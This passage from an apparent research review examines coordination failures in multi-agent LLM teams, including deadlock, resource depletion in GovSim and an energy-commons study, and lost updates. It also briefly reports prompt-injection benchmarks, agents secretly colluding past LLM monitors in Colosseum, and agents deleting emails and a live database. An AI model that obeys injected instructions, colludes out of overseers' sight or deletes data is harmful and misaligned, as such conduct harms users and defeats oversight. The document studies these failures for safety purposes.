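That arithmetic is little reassurance for a team that shares files or accounts. At the round table, a deadlock has to include everyone, but in a software project two agents are enough. Suppose agent A has locked the customer database and needs the only login to the payment system, while agent B is using that login and needs the database. Eight other agents may keep working, so the team will still look busy. A larger team has more opportunities for this kind of deadlock because it contains more pairs of agents (ten agents form 45 pairs).

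Remedies that work at the round table may also fail in other arrangements. Herescu and Palamidessi (2001), in *On the generalized dining philosophers problem*, show that Lehmann and Rabin's randomised methods don't work when philosophers share forks in arbitrary patterns, and propose a different method. The ordering rule based on seat number also depends on the ring. Numbering the resources works in other arrangements too, because the argument about rising numbers doesn't depend on who sits where. If both agents in the example had followed the rule "database first, then payment login", B would not have taken the login while it still needed the database.

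*DPBench* also forces agents to act at the same instant, which real agents seldom do, so its deadlock rates are a poor guide to how often working teams deadlock. Agents that act at different moments still deadlock if they hold locks for long enough, and LLM agents may hold them through minutes of reasoning. In the tasks that Lyu and colleagues designed to produce conflicts, most deadlocks arose because agents read widely at the start and later tried to change something a teammate had also read.

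Numbering the resources doesn't prevent every deadlock of that sort. If two agents hold read locks on the same file and both decide to edit it, each waits for the other to release its lock, and numbering can't help because only one resource is involved. To avoid this, an agent that might edit the file would have to lock it exclusively before reading it, which keeps its teammates out even if it changes nothing.

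An order is also hard to follow for an agent that finds out late what it needs. An agent that holds resource 7 and discovers that it needs resource 3 has to release 7 and start again, perhaps losing several minutes of work. For such tasks, it may be more efficient to let agents claim resources as they need them, watch for loops of agents waiting on each other, and restart whichever agent would lose the least work.

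Where a fixed locking order is practical, the software that grants the locks can enforce it by refusing any out-of-order request. *DPBench* instead put its rule in the agents' instructions, and the agents followed it in all 20 episodes. But with only 20 episodes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16%, which would be far too high for a team that claims shared resources hundreds of times a day.

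Teams whose agents never claim exclusive use of anything don't need deadlock prevention. For example, agents that each edit their own copy of a project can't deadlock over its files. They can still deadlock if they need things they can't copy, such as a test server or a login that allows one session at a time.

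## How do agents exhaust a resource they all need, and is that miscoordination?

Agents can use up a shared resource even without a deadlock. Suppose ten agents are researching one report and share a search service that accepts 1,000 queries an hour. Each agent sends 150 queries an hour, which would be fine if it worked alone. Together they use up the allowance in 40 minutes, and all ten have to wait for the rest of the hour.

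The search allowance is a common-pool resource, meaning that it is limited, several users can draw on it, and whatever one takes is gone for the others. It refills every hour however the agents behave. Overuse does more lasting damage to resources that regrow only from what is left. Fish are the usual example, and Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim around them in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Yuan and colleagues later used this resource game to test Theory of Scene.

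### Ten tons or twelve

In GovSim's fishing scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then see what everyone took and can talk about it. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months.

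If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and double to 100 again. The agents can repeat this every month and catch 600 tons in a year, or 650 if they empty the lake in the last month. If each tries to take 12 tons, they empty the lake in the third month.

| Month | Stock | Catch | Left | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

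The total catch is 160 tons, about a quarter of what the agents could have caught. Even at 11 tons each, the fish run out in the fourth month, after a total catch of 195 tons. The problem is hard to see in the first month, because everyone catches slightly more and the lake still recovers to 80 or 90 tons.

A selfish agent can lose by overfishing too. Suppose four agents keep taking 10 tons each a month and the fifth takes 12. The fish run out in the fifth month. If the agents share the last fish in proportion to what they asked for, the fifth agent ends up with about 57 tons, compared with the 120 it would have got by taking 10 a month all year.

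But this argument for restraint works only if the agent expects the others to hold back too. If it expects them to empty the lake next month, a ton left in the water doubles to two tons, which five agents then split, so it gets back only 0.4 tons and does better by taking the ton now. Restraint by everyone and a scramble by everyone can therefore both be stable among selfish agents, although restraint leaves all of them far better off. A known final month makes restraint less stable, because no agent has a reason to leave fish in the lake that month.

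### What the first experiments found

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, with each group made up of five copies of one model. Besides the lake, they used a shared pasture and a river polluted by factories, with the same arithmetic in all three. They wrote the instructions to avoid nudging the agents towards either cooperation or greed, and scored each agent by how much it collected.

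GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7% of runs and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%. Most of the models never did, and several used up the whole resource in the first month.

Many of these models seem to have had trouble working out a safe catch. When Piatti and colleagues asked single agents how much to take, without group discussion, no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also kept the resource going longer in the full game.

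The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. The sentence was based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" With it, runs lasted four months longer on average. This may show that moral reasoning helps, but the sentence also contained the safe limit, so the agents no longer had to calculate it.

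Conversation also helped. Among the four best models, overuse rose by about a fifth when the agents couldn't talk. In most conversations, the agents agreed on limits at or below the sustainable level.

In another test, four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, but the others persuaded it to take less.

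Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, with three runs per setup. They confirmed that large models could sustain the fish stock with or without the extra sentence, and that smaller models failed without it. They also found that in mixed groups, strong models could lead weaker ones to behave more like the strong models.

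### Newer models

Later results vary too much with the rules of the game to support a claim of steady improvement. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, ran a similar game with four agents and a pool worth $120. Five of the six models in the main results, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, kept the pool going in all five of their runs. The sixth, o4-mini, did so in two of five.

Borah's game makes restraint easier than GovSim does, though. An agent earns $1 for every $3 it takes from the pool, and the agents also earn equal shares of whatever remains. An agent that leaves $3 in the pool immediately gets 75 cents, as does each of its partners. In GovSim, an agent that leaves a fish gets nothing for it that month.

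The same models did much worse when power was unequal. When one agent, the "king", moved last and could take everything the others had left, GPT-5's success rate fell from 100% to zero. GPT-4o, however, still succeeded in every run, and its king took little until the final round.

Yuan and colleagues used GovSim's rules but didn't let the agents talk. With simple instructions, groups of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lasted a little over three of the 12 months on average (26.5%). They collected 155 units, about what five agents would get by each trying to take 12 units each month. The Theory of Scene instructions raised the total to 400 units.

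Telling agents to predict one another helped far less, and one version of the method made things worse. Yuan and colleagues suggest that an agent that expects the others to harvest decides to harvest first. This is the scramble described above, and it happened among copies that could all have gained by holding back.

Agents' beliefs about their partners can matter even when those beliefs don't change the payoffs. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, told GovSim agents how they regarded one another, how much they trusted one another, or how they responded to one another's proposals. In groups of three, agents told of positive relations did clearly better than agents told of negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. They didn't reliably do better than agents told nothing about their relations, so telling agents that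 they like each other is not a dependable remedy.

### Hardin, Ostrom and rules that agents write themselves

The standard account of depletion comes from Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons*. A herder who adds an animal to a shared pasture gets all the profit from it but bears only part of the damage from overgrazing. Every herder has the same reason to add another, and together they ruin the pasture.

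Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, argued in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that overuse of a shared resource is common but not inevitable. She described communities that had kept pastures, forests and irrigation systems going for generations. They had rules about who could take how much, watched each other's use, and punished first violations lightly and repeated ones more severely. Hardin's herders fail because they can't make or enforce such rules.

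In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let GovSim agents make rules. After fishing and talking, an agent could propose a law as a short program, for example to cap catches or fine anyone who took too much. Software tested the law, the agents voted, and any law that passed took effect automatically. Each agent also needed 7 units of fish a round and permanently left the game if it couldn't get them from its catch or savings.

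With a full-sized lake, the five agents needed 35 units a round and could safely take 50. The share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds with nobody starving was 52.5% without laws and 75% with them. Each figure covers 40 runs across eight models. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.211), so the evidence that self-made rules help is encouraging but weak.

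The laws did little when the lake shrank. In one version, the supply over the whole run only just matched what the agents needed, and 5% of runs succeeded with or without laws. In another, the lake eventually couldn't feed all five agents, and 2.5% of runs succeeded with laws and none without them.

In the second shrinking lake, the agents could avoid starvation only by removing a member or drawing on reserves from outside the lake. Agents often proposed laws to remove a member, but across all three lakes they passed only 1.6% of the proposals whose preview named who would be removed. When Rehm repeatedly put one such law to a vote, it passed 8% of the time if the preview named the member and 55% if the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units at the start raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, mostly because agents shared the reserve instead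 of removing anyone.

Few people would call a fight over who gets expelled miscoordination, because the agent that leaves loses and the others gain. The full-sized lake is harder to classify because it has plenty of fish for everyone.

### Four homes and one battery

Hammond and colleagues class depletion as conflict and use GovSim as their example, since each agent there gains from its own catch. Reid and colleagues similarly describe depletion as what happens when each agent rationally pursues its own principal's objective.

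*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) instead calls depletion a coordination failure, meaning that the agents' independent choices lead to a harmful outcome they could have avoided under the same conditions.

In their simulation, four homes share an energy reserve. Each home generates 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) more than it uses during the day, and needs 10 kWh at night. It can store the daytime surplus in its own battery, which leaves it 2.75 kWh short each night, or 11 kWh for the four homes together. An agent runs each home and makes four choices per round:

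- how much surplus to store in its own battery
- how much to contribute to the shared reserve
- how much to request from the reserve at night
- how much of its demand to switch off (up to 3 kWh)

If the homes ask for more than the reserve holds, each gets the same fraction of its request and has to buy the rest from the grid as expensive "fallback" energy.

The reserve can hold 60 kWh and starts at 30. Apart from contributions, it refills like a fish population, by

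*rS*(1 − *S*/*K*)

each day, where *S* is the amount stored, *K* the capacity and *r* the refill rate. Refilling is fastest when the reserve is half full, at *rK*/4, and stops when the reserve is empty or full. Heavy use also wears down the capacity.

The researchers varied how scarce energy was by changing only *r*. They measured scarcity as the homes' combined shortfall of 11 kWh divided by the fastest possible refill. At a scarcity of 0.8 the reserve can refill faster than the homes draw on it, at 1.0 it can just keep up, and at 1.1 and 1.2 it can't. Even at 1.2, the homes could keep the reserve stable if each cut its use by about half a kilowatt-hour a night.

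Every group consisted of four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3. The researchers told each agent to maintain its own electricity service throughout the run and warned it that drawing heavily on the reserve would reduce future capacity for everyone, including itself. They didn't tell it to protect the reserve or help the others, and the agents couldn't communicate. The agents also didn't know that each run lasted 24 rounds. The researchers ran each model ten times at each level of scarcity.

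### The reserve gap and two comparisons

To measure depletion, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared the reserve at the end of each night with the half-full level at which it refills fastest. If *S*ₜ is the amount left after night *t*, *M*ₜ is half the capacity at that point, and *T* is the number of rounds, the reserve gap is

(1/*T*) Σ max(0, *M*ₜ − *S*ₜ) / *M*ₜ.

A gap of 0 means that the reserve never ended a round below half full, and a gap of 1 means that it ended every round empty. A reserve that is half full for 12 rounds and then empty for 12 has a gap of 0.5, as does one that is a quarter full for all 24. Readers therefore can't tell from the gap alone when the reserve ran low.

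The researchers also calculated what two kinds of ideal decision-maker would do under the same rules. In the first calculation, a planner chose a single policy for all four homes to get the best total service. In the second, each home's policy served only that home, and a computer searched for a stable combination, in which no home could gain much by changing its policy alone. Both calculations counted a kilowatt-hour of fallback energy as twice as bad as a kilowatt-hour switched off.

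Both also needed a discount factor, which sets how much future service counts. At 0.95, each round counts 95% as much as the one before, so service about 14 rounds away counts half as much as service now, compared with about seven rounds at 0.90.

| Mean reserve gap | Scarcity 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
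| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| One planner, 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each home for itself, 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each home for itself, 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |

All three models preserved the reserve almost perfectly until demand exceeded the fastest refill, and then they ran it down. For each model, every run at a demand level of 1.1 had a larger gap than every run at 1.0. At 1.2, the reserve was practically empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs. The homes got through the first half of the run comfortably, and 93% to 99% of the fallback energy came in the second half.

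The planner's result shows that the agents could have avoided this. In the second comparison, selfish homes with a discount factor of 0.95 also preserved the reserve, so patient self-interest doesn't explain the depletion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the models behaved like impatient optimisers, because the models' gaps resemble those of selfish homes with discount factors of about 0.90 to 0.92.

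### Impatience, or no planning at all?

The case against patient self-interest is fairly strong, but it depends on a calculation in which homes use the same fractions every round (for example, always switching off a tenth of their flexible demand) and the computer finds only an approximately stable combination. Even among patient homes, there may be another stable combination in which each drains the reserve because the others do, and the GovSim arithmetic allows both kinds.

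The discount factor matters too, but 0.95 is a reasonable choice. The researchers told the agents to maintain service for as long as the run lasted, which gave them no reason to value later rounds much less than earlier ones. The selfish homes also preserved the whole reserve at 0.94.

The argument for impatience is weaker. In another test, the researchers raised both demand and the refill rate, keeping scarcity at 1.2. When a reserve refills quickly, saving energy brings benefits sooner, so even impatient homes should save more. At a discount factor of 0.90, the calculated gap was only 0.193, while the models' gaps were between 0.630 and 0.717.

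A much simpler rule fits one of the models better. Under this rule, each agent stores its whole surplus, uses it at night, and draws whatever it still needs from the reserve, without planning for the next day. Applying the rule to the study's equations gives the second row below.

| Reserve gap | Scarcity 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 with fast refill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each home for itself, 0.90 | 0.356 | 0.582 | 0.193 |
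| Meet tonight's needs only | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.717 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.630 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.630 |

Grok's results match the simple rule in all three cases. At scarcity 1.2, the rule empties the reserve in round 14, and Grok's agents emptied it in round 14.3 on average. They seem to have done little or nothing to save energy while the reserve lasted.

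Grok's agents did save energy once the shared supply was gone. At scarcity 1.2, they would have needed about 112 kWh of fallback energy if they had never switched anything off, but they used only 28 kWh. So they could reduce demand but waited until the shortage had arrived. GPT's and Gemini's agents held back more, though not enough.

The instructions may have contributed to this. Agents were told that the reserve gets "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full". That is true while the reserve is more than half full, but below that level it refills more slowly as it empties. An agent that took the instructions literally could expect a shrinking reserve to recover by itself. Each agent also saw only the current readings, with no record of earlier rounds, so it couldn't watch the reserve decline.

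Setting the models to reason for longer at scarcity 1.2 reduced Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102, but didn't significantly change GPT's or Grok's.

### How to separate the explanations

Each agent may plan badly, put its own service first, or want to save but fail to coordinate. Two more experiments could help distinguish these explanations. In one, a single model would control all four homes. In the other, four copies would run the homes as before, but with instructions to maximize the group's total service. If only one explanation were true, the reserve would fare as follows:

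| Cause of the depletion | One model runs all four homes | Four copies share a group goal |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning | Depleted | Depleted |
| Selfish goals | Preserved | Preserved |
| Failure to coordinate | Preserved | Depleted |

Real results would probably be mixed, but the size of each change would show which cause matters most. Giving the agents the refill formula and a record of past rounds would also show how much of the poor planning comes from missing information.

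Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran none of these tests. Their planner is a calculation, not a language model controlling four homes. They acknowledge that limited planning, a poor understanding of how the reserve refills, and failure to coordinate could all produce the pattern they saw.

Some of the GovSim experiments come close to testing how a single agent would manage the whole lake. When Piatti and colleagues questioned agents individually, most answers were unsustainable even without a group discussion, which suggests that poor planning was a large part of the problem in 2024. But the agents were still answering as one of several users, so their answers don't show what they would have done alone.

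Rehm put one agent in charge of the laws for the lake that couldn't feed everyone, while the other agents still made their own decisions about fishing. The success rate rose from 2.5% to 15%, which could be chance (p = 0.062).

The Theory of Scene result is the best evidence that agents can avoid depletion without changing their goal. Each agent still aimed to maximise its own long-run harvest, and none could talk, yet the resource lasted more than three times as long. But each agent also had to work out a division for the whole team, which may have made it think more like a planner. Because the instructions combine better planning with better coordination, the result doesn't show which of the two was missing.

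### Conflict, miscoordination or a mistake

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Hammond and colleagues classify a failure by the agents' goals, while Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues classify it by whether the agents could have avoided it. The same depletion can therefore count as conflict under the first definition and as a coordination failure under the second.

If miscoordination requires a shared goal, the energy experiment doesn't qualify, because each agent would rather a neighbour switched off its heating than switch off its own. GovSim agents that each want a large catch don't share a goal either.

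Calling the energy result a conflict can also mislead, because it suggests that the agents were competing. Grok's agents behaved as if they had not considered the future, and a home with its own private reserve might have drained it the same way. If so, the failure would be an individual mistake that all four agents happened to make.

The ten agents with the search allowance are a clearer case of miscoordination. They all want the same report, and none benefits from using more than its share if that leaves another agent without results. They run out only because nobody has divided the allowance.

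Agents with a shared goal can divide a resource fairly and still exhaust it. When Yuan and colleagues removed the section on roles from the GovSim agents' instructions, the agents tended to split the entire stock among themselves instead of the half they could safely take. The resource then lasted 58% of the time, down from 85%.

The cause affects which remedy will work. If one company owns all the agents, it can replace their private goals with a shared one. It can't do that for its competitors' agents, which may need monitoring and penalties of the kind Ostrom described. Neither remedy will help much if the agents can't work out how much is safe to take.

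A quota that software enforces can work in all three cases, as long as someone sets it correctly and updates it. In GovSim, a quota of 10 tons per agent is safe when the lake is full. If the stock has fallen to 80 tons, the same quota empties the lake in three months, while a quota of 8 tons keeps the stock stable.

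## Do existing lists of agent failures and safety tests record such harm?

Existing lists of agent failures and safety tests mostly don't record harm from miscoordination. Most safety tests check whether an agent does something it shouldn't, but the failures described so far can happen without any agent breaking a rule.

A typical test gives one agent a task, some tools and a simulated workplace, then compares what the agent did with a standard. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 safety tests published between April 2023 and March 2026. The standard in such tests may be a prohibition, a permission or the user's request. InjecAgent tests a prohibition by hiding an attacker's instructions in data that the agent reads, and the agent fails if it calls the attacker's tool. ST-WebAgentBench tests permission by giving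 web agents policies on matters such as user consent, and it counts a task as complete only if the agent also followed them. AgentDojo uses the user's request and measures whether an agent still does the user's task while someone tries to divert it.

### How two agents pass and a record disappears

Suppose a clinic uses two agents to maintain patient records. Agent A has to add a penicillin allergy to a patient's record, and agent B has to update the same patient's phone number. Both open the same version of the record. A adds the allergy and saves. B then changes the phone number in its older copy and saves the whole record, which erases the allergy entry.

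Both agents pass when an evaluator applies the three standards. Neither deleted a record or opened another patient's file, and both had permission to edit this one. Agent A added the allergy and Agent B updated the phone number, as their users had asked.

Testing each agent alone would not reveal the problem, because nothing else would change the record between the agent's reading and saving it. An evaluator who ran both agents together and inspected the final record would see that the allergy was missing, but would probably conclude that A had failed its task. To trace the loss to B's save, the evaluator has to compare the record just before that save with the record just after it. Comparing the saved record with the copy B opened would show only a new phone number.

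The other failures pass safety tests in the same way. Agents in a deadlock are only waiting. When ten agents use up a search allowance, each makes permitted queries, and when two agents do the same job, both are following their instructions.

In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues warn that agents can each pass their own evaluation and still fail as a system. They recommend testing the whole team in a controlled environment, starting with few agents and a limited range of actions. Testers would then introduce faults, such as a missing subagent or a delayed reply, and observe whether the team recovers. This requires many test runs, because the number of possible situations grows rapidly with the number of agents, and the same starting point can lead to different results. Introducing faults is not enough to find lost updates like the one in the clinic, where nothing malfunctioned. Testers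 would also have to vary when each agent reads and saves.

### Nine tests with several agents

Of the 40 tests that Li and colleagues surveyed, nine are mainly about risks from several agents. Seven of these involve collusion, fraud or an attack, such as a compromised agent that tries to manipulate its teammates. The other two measure whether agents leak private information. None is mainly about agents that get in each other's way while pursuing the same goal.

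Li and colleagues include miscoordination in their definition of multi-agent risk, describing it as agents working at cross-purposes. They rate test coverage of multi-agent risks as "high" based on the number of tests, but they point out that the tests are narrow. All nine run in sandboxes with a restricted set of tools, and six don't measure whether the agents also did useful work.

The closest match is Colosseum, which has agents allocate hospital resources or tickets, or schedule meetings. The agents are supposed to cooperate, but some may secretly form a coalition. Having another language model read the agents' messages was not enough to detect this reliably. That required measuring regret, which is how far a result falls short of a better one that was available. Measuring regret doesn't depend on finding a forbidden action, so it could also reveal a loss that nobody intended.

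The survey probably understates how much researchers have tested coordination, because Li and colleagues excluded benchmarks that measure only task performance. CooperBench and *DPBench* test coordination directly, but they score it by task performance, counting completed features and meals. A coordination failure can therefore be reported as poor performance in research on capabilities and be missing from research on safety. The survey also ended in March 2026, and its first author made the initial classifications alone, with language models flagging possible errors for review.

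A good score on other safety tests can't replace a coordination test. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four single-agent benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models' safety similarly. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). If tests of a single agent's conduct don't predict each other's results, there is little reason to expect them to predict how well a team of agents coordinates.

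### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

Lists of failures might record such harm better than safety tests do, because they are often built from logs of what went wrong. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, contains the best-known list. In an earlier version, they studied seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks with six expert annotators. In the latest version, they built the list from 150 traces (records of what the agents said and did) and then applied it to 1,642 traces.

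The list has 14 failure modes in three groups: poor specification of the task or system, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Annotators agreed closely on which labels to apply, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is good evidence that different readers can use the list consistently, but it doesn't show that the list is complete, because annotators can agree on the available labels even if some failures have no label.

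The list has no named failure mode for overwriting, deadlock or exhaustion. The closest mode to duplicated work is step repetition, in which a team needlessly repeats something it has already done. That would also cover one agent stuck in a loop, but not two agents that start the same search at the same moment, since neither is repeating a completed step.

The choice of systems may explain these gaps. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which lists failures among agents that work for different people or organisations, Cemri and colleagues studied systems whose agents share a coordinator and a workspace. Agents that take turns in one conversation have little chance to overwrite each other or deadlock. The 2026 paper also argues that step repetition doesn't arise when each agent keeps its own context. But Carlini's agents each had their own context and still fixed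 the same bug, so step repetition and duplicated work are different failures.

Reid and colleagues cite a finding that roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems was miscoordination between agents. Their examples are agents that withhold information, don't ask for clarification, drift from the task, or act differently from what their reasoning said. The last two can happen to an agent working alone, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often teams suffer the four failures discussed here.

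### Two reports, two places for the same failure

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists six failure modes for agents that all belong to one organisation. Duplicated work appears under failed communication and under "deficient theory of mind", in which an agent wrongly predicts what its teammates know or will do. Competition for limited resources appears under "mixed motive dynamics", in which agents pursue goals that partly conflict. The other three are errors that spread, agents that share the same blind spots, and agents that agree too readily.

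Reid and colleagues give an invented example of how a company can lose money without any agent disobeying. A forecasting agent predicts that demand for old games consoles will rise by 300%. The inventory agent orders large quantities, expecting the current price to hold. The pricing agent sees the same trend and raises the price by 250%. Customers stop buying just as the stock arrives. Reid and colleagues attribute this to deficient theory of mind, since the inventory and pricing agents did not consider what the other would do.

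In the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues sort failures by who governs the agents. When one organisation governs all of them, they define miscoordination as one agent misunderstanding what another hands over. Their main remedy is a structured form with required fields, so that an agent notices missing information instead of guessing. This would help with vague assignments, but it would not have protected the allergy record, because A and B never handed each other anything.

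Reid and colleagues put depletion of a shared resource in a later chapter, on agents from several organisations, under "strategic and incentive failures". Like Hammond and colleagues, they treat it as a conflict of interests. Yet their first example, in which one organisation's team of agents uses up its daily credits for an online service, resembles the shared search allowance. They allow "organisation" to mean a division or a team, so the category would cover credits shared between rival departments. It fits poorly when the agents are all working on one job for one owner.

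The table shows where each of the four failures would fit. For the 2026 report, "none" means that none of its categories for agents within one organisation fits.

| | Cemri and colleagues | Reid and colleagues, 2025 | Reid and colleagues, 2026 | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duplicated work** | Step repetition, in part | Communication; theory of mind | None | General "coordination failures" |
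| **Overwriting** | None | None | None | One agent's misuse of a tool |
| **Deadlock** | None | None | None | General "coordination failures" |
| **Exhaustion** | None | Mixed motives | Strategic failures between organisations | General "coordination failures" |

Overwriting appears most clearly in Li and colleagues' list, but they class it as an error by one agent, alongside deleting files and emailing the wrong person. That classification fits an agent that carelessly replaces a file it could see was in use. In the clinic example, it would put the blame on B, which had no sign that the record had changed.

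Engineers who run shared databases already have names for some of these problems. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of failure lists, cites deployment studies that name write conflicts, stale reads (acting on an out-of-date copy) and lock contention (agents competing for the same lock). These terms cover the mechanism behind a lost update and some of the waiting that can lead to deadlock, so a lack of vocabulary doesn't explain the gap in the safety lists.

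### A failed task and a harmed person

Lists of task failures and lists of harms record different things. Cemri and colleagues define a failure as a team not achieving the intended task. Whoever paid for the work usually bears the loss. For instance, when Carlini's agents overwrote each other's bug fixes, they wasted his money.

The missing allergy could injure a patient who never used either agent. A list of task failures might record the omission, but only as an unfinished update, in the same category as a missing function in a test program. A drained energy reserve can likewise leave other households short, whether or not the agents' owner got what it wanted.

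Agents can also cause harm while appearing to complete every task, as with the faulty trial copy in Lyu and colleagues' cluster experiment. Conversely, most failed runs in CooperBench harmed nobody because the programs were test exercises.

The literature tends to treat coordination failures and safety failures separately. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) sorted more than sixty named error categories from 27 papers into six groups, with coordination failures in one and safety failures in another. Only two of the papers were mainly about coordination. The split makes benchmarks easier to compare, but some failures, such as a lost medical record, belong in both groups.

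The 2025 Gradient Institute report by Reid and colleagues distinguishes a failure mode, a way for a system to go wrong, from a risk, which also includes how likely and how severe the consequences are. Its list of failure modes leaves out severity because that depends on where the organisation uses the agents. This is reasonable for a general guide, but an organisation that uses only the list would put a duplicated web search and a duplicated payment in the same category.

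### Few documented incidents

Public records contain few well-documented cases of several agents causing harm in this way. Reid and colleagues wrote in 2026 that real-world data on agent failures of all kinds is scarce. General collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor include a case only after it becomes public, and companies have reputational reasons to keep failures private. The two dramatic cases that Reid and colleagues mention each involved a single agent. One deleted the emails of Meta's alignment director, and the other deleted a company's live database.

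The best-documented failure involving several agents in Reid and colleagues' report is the AI Village's search for a contact list that never existed. Each agent spent more than eight hours on it before a person intervened. The report classifies the case as drift in shared understanding rather than miscoordination, because a false belief spread through the agents' files and memories. Like much of the other evidence about teams of agents, the case comes from a public experiment. The main loss was the agents' time.

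*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalogue of 63 incidents from working deployments, including runaway loops, endless retries and exhausted budgets. These categories are not specific to teams, since a single agent that keeps retrying a failed request can also exhaust a budget.

The small number of cases partly reflects how companies use agents. In mid-2026, the industry representatives Reid and colleagues consulted seldom connected agents to each other deliberately, although coding products already ran several at once. Agents working for different employees could still interact by accident through shared documents, calendars and codebases, where one agent can overwrite another's changes. The consultations covered only a selection of companies, so they give only a rough idea of how common such encounters are.

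Some incidents may also go unnoticed. The clinic's staff might conclude that nobody had ever entered the allergy. To find out what happened, they would need the record's edit history, showing which version each agent opened and when it saved its changes. Without that history, neither the clinic nor the people who maintain an incident database would have a reason to count the case as a failure of two agents.

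## How can the size and severity of the harm be measured?

An evaluator can measure the harm by scoring the team's whole attempt at a job (a run) and comparing it with what would have happened under a stated alternative (the baseline). Scoring the agents one by one doesn't work. In the clinic, for example, agents A and B would both get full marks for a run that left a patient's allergy out of the record.

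Four baselines are useful for teams of agents, and each answers a different question:

- The best feasible joint plan shows how far the team fell short of what it could have achieved, which is how Hammond and colleagues define miscoordination.
- One agent doing all the work shows whether the team was worth using.
- The same agents with pre-assigned tasks show what the team lost by dividing the work itself.
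- No deployment shows whether anyone is worse off than if the agents had never run.

### One result, four scores

In the coding experiment by Mieczkowski and colleagues, the median speedup relative to a single agent was 0.88 for self-assigned teams and 1.36 for pre-assigned teams. The self-assigned teams were therefore 12% slower than one agent and about 35% slower than the pre-assigned teams (1 − 0.88/1.36).

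The table applies these figures to a job that takes one agent 60 minutes and a team whose agents choose their own tasks 68 minutes. The first row uses Amdahl's law, which limits five agents to a 3.57-fold speedup when 90% of the work can run in parallel.

| Baseline | Time under the baseline | Speed lost by the self-assigned team |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan (upper limit on speed) | 17 minutes | 75% |
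| Pre-assigned team | 44 minutes | 35% |
| One agent | 60 minutes | 12% |
| No deployment | Job not done | None |

These percentages only illustrate the effect of the baseline, because the medians cover different kinds of project and sizes of team. The percentage also depends on whether it measures speed or time, since a team that loses 35% of its speed takes about 55% longer to do the same work.

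A manager deciding whether to pay for a team would compare it with one agent, while an engineer deciding how to divide the work would compare it with a team whose tasks were assigned in advance. If whoever assigned those tasks misjudged which ones depend on others, a team that divides its own work can look efficient simply because it is being compared with a badly organized one.

The comparison with one agent also needs care. Sun and colleagues define a "collaboration tax" as the average score of one agent that has a whole problem, minus the average score of two copies of the agent that each have part of it. They used 32 tasks that a single agent can usually solve, so that a low score for the pair would reflect poor coordination rather than a hard problem. The pair can review its answer several times while exchanging messages, so the researchers also let the single agent review its answer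 once.

All 11 models lost the most on spatial tasks, such as finding a path, and the least on constraint puzzles. The weakest models lost roughly half of what they scored alone. In a few cases the tax was negative, meaning the pair did better than the single agent. This can happen because having one agent work alone is not the best feasible plan, so a tax of zero doesn't prove that the pair coordinated well. Likewise, five agents that finish a fully divisible job twice as fast as one agent beat the single-agent baseline but still waste 60% of their capacity.

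Evaluators can report a loss as a difference or as a share of the baseline, and the choice may change how models compare. If one model's success rate falls from 50% to 30% and another's from 20% to 12%, the first loses 20 percentage points and the second only 8, but each loses 40% of its baseline. In CooperBench, Khatua and colleagues found smaller gaps between solo and paired work for the Qwen models than for the leading models, but the Qwen models also had much lower solo scores.

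### When nobody knows the best plan

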